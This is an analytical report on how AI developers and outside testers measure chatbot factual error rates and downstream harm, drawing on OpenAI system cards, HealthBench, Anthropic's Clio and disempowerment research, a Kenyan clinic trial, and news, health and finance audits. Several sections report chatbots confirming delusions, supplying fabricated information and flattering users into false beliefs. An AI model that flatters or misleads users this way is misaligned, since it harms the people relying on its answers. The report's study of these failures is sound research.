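Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The share of responses with at least one error would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If a new model reduced the chance of error by 23%, to 7.7%, and still made 10 claims per response, that share would drop to 55%. If it made 12.5 claims per response, the share would drop only to 63%, a relative decrease of 3%.

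| Invented example | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 10 | 12.5 |
| Share of claims wrong | 10% | 7.7% |
| True claims per response | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| False claims per response | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Responses with any error | 65% | 63% |

In this example, GPT-5.5 makes 2.5 more true claims per response and almost the same number of false ones. A parent who only wants to know a dose is better off, because any single claim is more likely to be true. Someone who follows every step of a long answer about a tax return gains very little, because they still act on almost the same number of false claims.

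Shorter answers lower the share of responses that contain an error, even if each claim is as likely to be wrong as before. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations. It also reports that GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter on HealthBench, its public test of health answers. If the answers to flagged conversations shrank as much, a response that had 12.5 claims would now have about 7. If 7.7% of claims were still wrong, the share of responses containing an error would fall from 63% to 43%.

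GPT-6 Sol may well be more accurate, but the GPT-6 card describes only how often responses contain errors and how often the model repeats an error that a user reported. A model can reduce both by claiming less. The share of claims that are wrong would help show whether the model is more accurate or just makes fewer claims. OpenAI reported that share for GPT-5.5 and for the August update, but not for GPT-5.6 in July or for GPT-6.

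Short answers can also leave out warnings, which an error rate doesn't count because an omission isn't a factual error. On HealthBench, which gives credit for covering the right details, GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower than its predecessor after adjustment for length. OpenAI links the drop to shorter answers that covered fewer of those details. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' uses, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.3 points higher.

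### Medicine, law and finance

In December 2025 OpenAI published separate results for five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With web browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each. OpenAI doesn't specify in the text whether the rate is per claim or per response, but Aigazine's overall figures suggest it is per claim. If so, answers with errors could still be fairly common. An answer with 10 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has about a 10% chance of containing an error.

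Medicine was not among the five subjects. OpenAI later introduced a high-stakes set that includes medicine, but combines it with law and finance. A single rate for all three can improve even if the medical answers get worse, and a parent or a medicines regulator would have no way to tell.

OpenAI reports on health separately through HealthBench, which contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own marking criteria. The score can show what kind of question a model handles badly, though it isn't an error rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant was less accurate than its predecessor when the user's local healthcare context might matter but wasn't obvious. Children's paracetamol, for instance, comes in different strengths in different countries, so a dose in millilitres that is right in one country could be wrong in another.

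OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more information when something might be missing. If a parent doesn't mention the child's weight, for example, the model needs to ask for it. An overall error rate would not have revealed either weakness, so for health at least, some of what OpenAI publishes is more informative than the production rate it dropped.

### Large improvements from an unknown level

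OpenAI's announcements, and much of the text in its cards, describe factual errors as a change from the previous model. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. In August, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, both on the high-stakes set and on the other two.

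GPT-5.3 Instant had already reduced errors by 26.8% on high-stakes subjects with web search. If all three tests used the same prompts and settings, the share of errors remaining would be:

0.732 × 0.475 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14

That would be a fall of 86% in about five months. But the tests may well have differed. eWeek gives separate results for GPT-5.3 Instant with and without web search. In the text of the May and August cards, OpenAI says that the grader had web access but doesn't say whether the model being tested did.

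Even if the 86% reduction were reliable, it would not show how often ChatGPT gives wrong medical answers. Suppose the reduction on difficult prompts carried over to ordinary ones. An error rate that started at 20% would now be 2.8%, or 28,000 wrong answers in a million, while one that started at 2% would now be 0.28%, or 2,800 in a million. The charts in the cards can give an error rate for the difficult prompts, but not for the questions most people ask.

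The size of the improvement also depends on which model a person uses. GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently the new default for free users in August, reduced factual errors by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI ran that card's safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because those settings account for "the vast majority of usage". Its stated conclusions in December, by contrast, were about GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a production rate for a reasoning model doesn't necessarily apply to someone who uses the default model.

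### Figures from Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic reports factual accuracy in another way. It found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A single error rate would hide this trade-off. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

For example, suppose a model starts answering 10 questions it used to abstain on, and gets 7 right and 3 wrong. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the model gains 4 points if the confidence target is 0.5 but loses 20 points if the target is 0.9. The change would suit someone preparing for a quiz but not someone choosing a dose of medicine. The result doesn't give an error rate for ordinary use of Claude, because these are test questions.

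xAI has published something closer to that. When it launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it gave a hallucination rate for a sample of real information-seeking queries from its users. OpenAI was therefore not the only company that could produce such a figure.

### Reasons for not publishing a production rate

OpenAI says it uses difficult prompts because they provide "a sensitive research signal over time". This is statistically sound. Suppose a new model makes 20% fewer errors than the old one. If the error rate on difficult prompts falls from 50% to 40%, a developer needs about 390 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the error rate on ordinary prompts falls from 1% to 0.8%, the developer needs about 35,000 answers from each.

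That is a reason to add difficult prompts, but a weak reason to drop the representative ones. Grading is automated, and OpenAI has already analysed about 1.3 million conversations in its research on deployment simulation. A public estimate also needn't be precise enough to detect a small improvement. A margin of error of half a percentage point would be enough for someone who doesn't know whether the rate is 1% or 10%.

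A stronger objection is that people will compare figures that aren't comparable. OpenAI's HealthBench scores show how easily this could happen. They are out of 100, without any adjustment for length:

| System card | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 47.6 | |
| March 2026 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| May 2026 | 51.5 | 47.9 |

OpenAI's March system card lists GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant together, and the newer model scores 1.3 points worse. Comparing its March score with the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 Instant in December would make it look 6.5 points better. By May, OpenAI was using an updated version of the test, and both models' scores had changed again. Scores can also be wrong when first published. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after releasing the model's system card, because it had misconfigured the test.

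In the same table, OpenAI retests older models and lists them beside the new one, which makes comparisons within a card much fairer than comparisons between cards. One remedy would be for OpenAI to do the same with an error rate on representative prompts.

OpenAI has continued to publish production estimates for other behaviour. In March 2026, it forecast that about 47 in 100,000 outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would violate its harassment policy. The forecast was about 56 in 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

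Most of that last drop probably came from a change in OpenAI's simulation method since the GPT-5.5 card. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same method, harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly. Its harassment forecasts therefore had the same problem that error rates would have, but OpenAI still published them, with a warning.

OpenAI's forecasts of "fabricated facts" are a poor substitute for a production rate of factual errors because they cover only statements that the model's own written reasoning contradicts. The results for GPT-5.5 suggested an increase in such statements, though OpenAI said this might be partly a false alarm. OpenAI forecast another increase for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not list it as significant. It played down the forecast increase because the rate was very low and the grader imprecise, but an imprecise grader would make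 a decrease just as hard to trust.

Some of these difficulties come from protecting users' privacy. OpenAI suspected that the false alarms for GPT-5.5 came from the process that removes identifying details from conversations. If that process deletes a name the user supplied, for instance, a grader could mistake the model's use of the name for an invention. To protect privacy, OpenAI also cannot release the conversations for outsiders to check its grading. But a percentage calculated from thousands of conversations reveals nothing about any one of them, so privacy is not a good reason to withhold the rate itself.

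None of these objections justifies leaving the rate out altogether. Without it, people outside OpenAI have to guess what share of answers contain a major error. Major errors are the only step between an answer and a loss that a developer can measure without following its users. A regulator could survey people about how often they act on medical advice from ChatGPT, but without the error rate it couldn't estimate how many had acted on a wrong answer. OpenAI could supply the rate by running its newest model and the one before it on the same representative prompts, with the same grader, and reporting medicine separately.

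## Do developers follow what happens after a wrong answer?

Developers study what happens in their chatbots' conversations much more closely than what happens afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched very large numbers of real conversations for signs of trouble and published the rates they found. But most of this work covers only the conversations themselves, so it can't show whether, for example, a parent went on to give a child the wrong dose.

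A developer can track wrong answers at four levels, and may do one without the others:

| Level of tracking | What OpenAI could learn about wrong paracetamol doses |
|---|---|
| Collecting user reports | Which wrong doses parents noticed and reported |
| Measuring behaviour in real conversations | How often ChatGPT gives a wrong dose |
| Following users | Whether parents gave the dose, and what happened to the children |
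| Keeping a register of harms | How many children became ill, how badly, and over what period |

Published work shows only the minimum that developers do, because they don't publish everything they measure. OpenAI, for example, left its tests for factual errors out of its March 2026 system cards. A developer could also be tracking what happens to injured users, or keeping a list of them, without telling anyone.

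### What user reports miss

OpenAI's sets of user-flagged conversations leave out errors that no user noticed. Anthropic lets users rate Claude's answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and these ratings have the same weakness.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, which they often regretted. So ratings can reveal mistakes that users regret, but they are a poor way to find mistakes that users still believe.

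### Searching millions of conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic has Claude read users' conversations. Having people read a million conversations would take far too many staff and expose things that users expected to stay private. Claude summarises one feature of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. The system then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and any whose description still contains private information. Analysts read the remaining descriptions instead of the conversations.

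The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio's categories were 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a serious obstacle to this kind of measurement.

The rule against small groups protects privacy but hides rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size. At that size, a group of ten conversations about children who became ill after a wrong dose would not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding rare behaviour and can't show what people do outside the conversation.

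### Signs that users believed or acted

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, along with classifiers that rate individual conversations, to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, or making judgements or taking actions that don't reflect one's values. Of these, inaccurate beliefs are the closest to factual error.

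A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. For conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered.

| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
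|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

A "severe" rating for beliefs meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Some users who came to believe conspiracy theories then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. They described consequences including financial losses, legal trouble and damage to their health. The study therefore tracks what happened to some users after the answer, but only through what they typed in the same conversation.

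It also gives a rough idea of how often users believe misleading answers. The researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Assuming the sample contained no others, about one in ten (720 ÷ 7,200) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The true share may be higher, because a user can believe Claude and close the app without saying so. The figure may not apply to ordinary factual errors, because Claude usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought and seldom by making things up.

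The classifier's accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. Any classifier built to detect distortions of reality might miss a confident, ordinary-looking answer that gives the wrong dose.

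The researchers examined each conversation separately. If a parent asked about a dose on Monday and opened a new chat on Tuesday because the child was vomiting, the researchers would not have connected the two.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI has measured some equally rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT:

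| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers suicidal thoughts and less explicit signs.)

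Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because some people in any population of 800 million are suicidal, and OpenAI did not report whether these users felt better or worse after using ChatGPT.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that it must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or the share of flagged cases that were real. The uncertainty could be large. If the system wrongly flagged 3 users in 10,000, those false alarms would make up almost half of the 7 in 10,000 counted as showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

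More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI define good responses and improve ChatGPT's answers. The company estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The update didn't make ChatGPT more accurate in general. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the updated model got 52% of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrong, compared with 49% for the previous version.

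Although distress is different from being misled, if OpenAI can estimate the frequency of a sign that appears in only 1 message in 10,000, it could also search for users who say they followed ChatGPT's medical advice and got worse. The search would miss everyone who never came back to report it, but it would give OpenAI a minimum count.

### A study that called patients

OpenAI has taken part in one study that went much further, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). It followed patients of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, whose clinicians used an AI assistant called AI Consult. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit, but the clinician still made every decision. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for an optional warning and red for a warning that the clinician had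 to acknowledge.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. AI Consult also ran in the background for the other clinicians but hid its warnings from them, so the researchers knew what those clinicians would have seen.

A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits, without knowing which ones had involved AI Consult. During the main part of the study, which began in March after a month of familiarisation, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of all four kinds:

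| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Rate without AI Consult | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them. For example, avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits means the error rate falls by 5.5 percentage points, which is 16% of about 35%.

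When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care.

The benefit also depended on whether clinicians acted on the warnings. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. After Penda fixed technical problems and began coaching the clinicians who had the tool, the share fell to 20% of their visits but stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda could measure this from its computer records, without contacting patients.

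The study also used Penda's routine phone calls to patients eight days after a visit, which about 39% of those in the study answered. In the AI Consult group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would have needed about 24,000 responses from each group, and they had fewer than 8,000. So the study found a clear fall in errors but no clear improvement in patients' health, which an error rate alone would not have shown.

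Staff also filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool. AI Consult had run in the background and produced several red warnings recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was not shown them. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but red warnings did not appear reliably that early in the study, and the clinician may never have seen them.

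The reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice created a new risk. In three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable medicine. Finding no harmful advice in 20,589 visits is reassuring, but the true rate could still be up to about 1 in 7,000, even if staff reported every harm. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, so it was not independent.

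Consumers use ChatGPT in very different circumstances from Penda's clinicians, who were trained and used AI Consult only to check decisions they had already begun to make. A parent may have nothing but ChatGPT's answer. Penda also had medical records, phone numbers and a comparison group. The study measured how well AI catches human errors, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm AI's own errors cause. OpenAI could still copy the method by comparing similar groups, checking what people did with the advice, and asking them later how they are.

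### What companies disclose about harm

Penda's safety reports serve as a small register of harms. Any staff member can report an injury or a near miss, and Penda's clinical team reviews every report. The AI Incident Database is a much broader register, kept by outsiders. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Outsiders have to wait for an incident to become public, but a developer could start from the conversation that contained the wrong answer.

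Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed how much 13 AI companies disclose about their main models. Among the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators are seven on monitoring after release and seven on impact:

| Company | Monitoring after release | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 86% |
| Writer | 86% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | 71% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 14% |
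| Anthropic | 57% | 29% |
| Amazon | 57% | 0% |
| Google | 43% | 29% |
| Mistral | 43% | 14% |
| Meta | 29% | 14% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 43% | 29% |

A high score on the index doesn't mean that a company tracks harm from wrong answers. The monitoring indicators cover things like rewards for finding security flaws, procedures for reporting misuse, and ways for users to give feedback. The impact indicators cover who uses the model and whether the company has assessed its benefits. IBM could therefore score 100% for monitoring without knowing whether a wrong answer had ever hurt anyone. OpenAI also gets no credit for its work on distress because no indicator covers it, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

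The index measures only disclosure, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a company does nothing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's information themselves.

Even so, the index shows that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. This gap is more basic than the lack of harm counts, because outsiders can't estimate serious losses without knowing how many answers the model gives.

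### Reasons for not following users

The most obvious difficulty is that the harm happens outside the chat, often later. Serious harm may also be so rare that contacting users at random would be almost useless. In the earlier invented example, 100 million answers led to 500 serious losses, all from 50,000 wrong answers about medicines. If each answer went to a different person and OpenAI contacted 10,000 of them at random, it would expect to find 0.05 serious losses. If it contacted 10,000 people who had received one of the wrong answers about medicines, it would expect to find 100. If only 39% of them replied, as at Penda, it would still expect to hear about 39.

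OpenAI would first have to find those answers, probably with an automated grader and pharmacists to remove the false alarms. It would also have to warn the users straight away, which might prevent some of the losses it was trying to count. Preventing them would make the study less informative, but it would also be the best reason to do it. So the delay between answer and harm makes tracking harder, but it doesn't excuse developers for not doing it.

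Many users also don't know that they were misled. Most of the Claude users who adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret. Patients can misjudge their care too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. These findings are a good reason not to rely on complaints or satisfaction scores. Developers could instead ask users what they did and what happened next, then have an expert compare their replies with the original answer.

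When a business builds a product on a developer's model, the business may hold the only record of what happened to its customers. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer say they lack information from such businesses about how people use their models. Anthropic's published Clio results also exclude business customers. This limits what developers can track for those products, although the Penda study shows that a developer and its customer can agree to share data. The limit doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude's consumer app, where the developer has both the conversation and the account.

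Privacy is a stronger objection. Few people would want a call from OpenAI about a medical question they thought was private. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to studying single conversations, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. But in safety investigations, Anthropic already turns off some of Clio's privacy protections and can trace the results to individual accounts, with access restricted to a few authorised staff.

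Privacy is a good reason not to track what happens to every user, but developers can still follow those who agree to it for research. At Penda, patients had agreed to follow-up calls and to research use of their data in 78% of eligible visits. The share of ChatGPT users who agreed would probably be lower, and volunteers may differ from other users.

Finally, a company that records harm creates evidence that people could use against it in court. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could make lawsuits more likely, and Tamkin and colleagues add that competition discourages companies from releasing data about how people use their products. These pressures help explain developers' silence but don't justify it, since the people the product might hurt need the information most. A developer could reduce the legal risk by publishing totals without details of individual cases, or by giving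 the records to an independent body. The same pressures also make a developer's silence hard to interpret, because a company that had counted its injured users would have as much reason to say nothing as one that had never checked.

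## What do outside tests of public AI services find?

Outsiders can test public AI services by asking them questions and checking the answers, though they can't read users' conversations or contact those users. Broadcasters, doctors, academics and a consumer group have run such tests. Their results range from 9% of answers being wrong to 45% having a significant problem. Much of that range comes from which questions the testers chose and what they counted as a problem.

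### News

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

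Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the assistant confused opinion with fact or added its own opinions.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of the five | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

Only the accuracy figure is close to a factual error rate. An answer could be entirely true and still fail on sourcing if the assistant gave no source or linked to a page that didn't support the claim. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mainly because of its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

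Many of the errors were facts that had gone out of date. When asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

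The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they complain in the same report that AI assistants take readers away from publishers. This matters more for ratings of context or tone than for ratings of accuracy, because anyone can check a fact such as a date.

Fact-checkers test chatbots with claims they already know to be false. Full Fact (2026), a British charity, asked several chatbots about faked images and false claims circulating online. Some repeated the misinformation even after Full Fact had published an article about it. These examples show that errors happen, but not how often. Full Fact has since begun a public benchmark. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a ten-week audit of five leading models found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time.

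NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, also tests chatbots on false claims in the news. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the share of answers with false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots began to search the web. If every answer either repeated the false claim, corrected it or refused, the drop in refusals also raised the share of corrections, from 51% to 65%.

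The newest test of this kind had more favourable results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

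### Google's AI Overviews

Those summaries probably reach more people than any chatbot, because Google shows them to users who only meant to search. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how accurate Google's version, AI Overviews, is. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reprints the results. Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. It found that 85% of the overviews were accurate in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

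The article adds that Google therefore gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, when many searches produce no overview and SimpleQA is deliberately hard.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The first complaint has some merit, since Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, which could account for up to a third of the 9% that Oumi marked wrong. Webb (2026) points out in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on the cleaned-up version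 that Google prefers.

Google's second complaint is correct, but it doesn't show whether 9% is too high or too low. SimpleQA's questions are hard for a model that relies on memory, but many should be easy for a search engine because the answer is on Wikipedia and doesn't change. There is no such page for a parent's question about a feverish baby, so AI Overviews could be wrong more often on ordinary questions than on SimpleQA.

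Oumi also checked whether the pages that Google linked to supported what the overview said. Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers 1,609 searches, the ones for which Oumi could retrieve both the overview and the exact passages it cited:

| Result | Searches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and sources support every claim | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, but with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
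| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

"Untrustworthy" in Webb's title covers the second row as well as the third. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the user can't check it by following the link. This weakens Google's advice to double-check responses. The share of correct overviews that lacked full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3.

Oumi marked an overview correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. If the question was what year a museum opened, an overview that gave the right year but the wrong city would still pass. The share of overviews with any factual error could therefore be well above 9%.

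Only 158 searches gave usable results under both versions of Gemini. Among those, the number of wrong answers fell from about 17 to about 9, so the evidence that Gemini 3 is more accurate is weaker than the headline suggests. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims and advertises them in its report on the study.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* raises the question of whether people would have found more accurate information without the overviews. This is a better question than either side raised, because ordinary web pages contain mistakes too. Oumi didn't compare the two, so the 9% error rate can't show whether AI Overviews leave the public better or worse informed.

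### Health

The most detailed medical test, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), includes a comparison. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They changed enough details to protect the patients' privacy, then made ten variants of each case by altering facts that shouldn't affect the advice.

The team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. An AI grader then compared each model's advice with these ratings, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

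The latest version of the study, which uses models from 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The specialised tools had the lowest rates.

One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving it more slowly, with extra medication.

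More than 80% of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found, however, were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions don't count as factual errors, so a developer that checked only whether the system's statements were true would detect at most a fifth of them. The worst system made severe errors in 24.6% of cases. If it made one in each of those cases, and 80% were omissions, it recommended something severely harmful in only about 5% of all cases.

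These percentages don't measure how often patients are injured. No patient received the advice, and one could be hurt only if a doctor followed it without noticing what was wrong or missing. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as omitted if the model had implied it without stating it. And the team had picked cases for their clinical significance, leaving out the many visits at which almost any advice would be safe. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as "real-world clinical event rates".

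They also calculated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. This is a weak comparison, because few doctors would do nothing. A fairer one comes from 101 American generalist physicians, who each worked through six of the cases, some with AI and some without. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources. But they often left out good suggestions that the model had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone.

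Doctors who ignore good suggestions may also ignore bad ones, in which case fewer errors would reach patients than the 24.6% implies. Unaided doctors also make mistakes, so some of the potential harm in the AI's advice would have existed without the AI.

Two tests come closer to the situation of patients who ask a chatbot directly, with no doctor in between. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of 222 patient questions, in which 5% to 13% of the answers from four older models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3) were unsafe. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". These tests also rated the answers rather than what happened to patients.

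### Money and consumer rights

In 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on 15 common personal finance questions. Its experts marked each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

Like HealthBench scores, these scores show the share of marks earned, not the share of answers that were right. A score of 58% could mean that every answer earned a little over half the marks, or that 58% of answers earned full marks and the rest earned none. The two would affect someone choosing a pension very differently.

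Google replied that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and an earlier Which? test supports that. That test, *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, covers 40 questions from September 2025 on money, law, health and travel. Perplexity ranked first of six tools, with an overall score of 71%, but came joint last in the 2026 test, with 60%. Perplexity may have got worse, but different questions could also explain the change, so neither ranking is much use for choosing a tool.

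The individual mistakes are better evidence than the scores. In 2025, researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. In 2026, Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT sent users to a pensions service that no longer exists. When the researchers didn't say they were in the UK, several tools gave answers about travel insurance that applied to Americans.

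OpenAI said that its own tests, with web search switched on, produced different results from those Which? described. That is quite possible, since the same question can produce different answers at different times, but it also means that a user can't count on getting the better answer.

### Real conversations from 2023

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) used questions from real users, whereas the testers above chose their own. Its dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 English conversations from a public collection, each with two questions and two answers. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so the answers come from models of the GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4 generation, which long predate every product described above.

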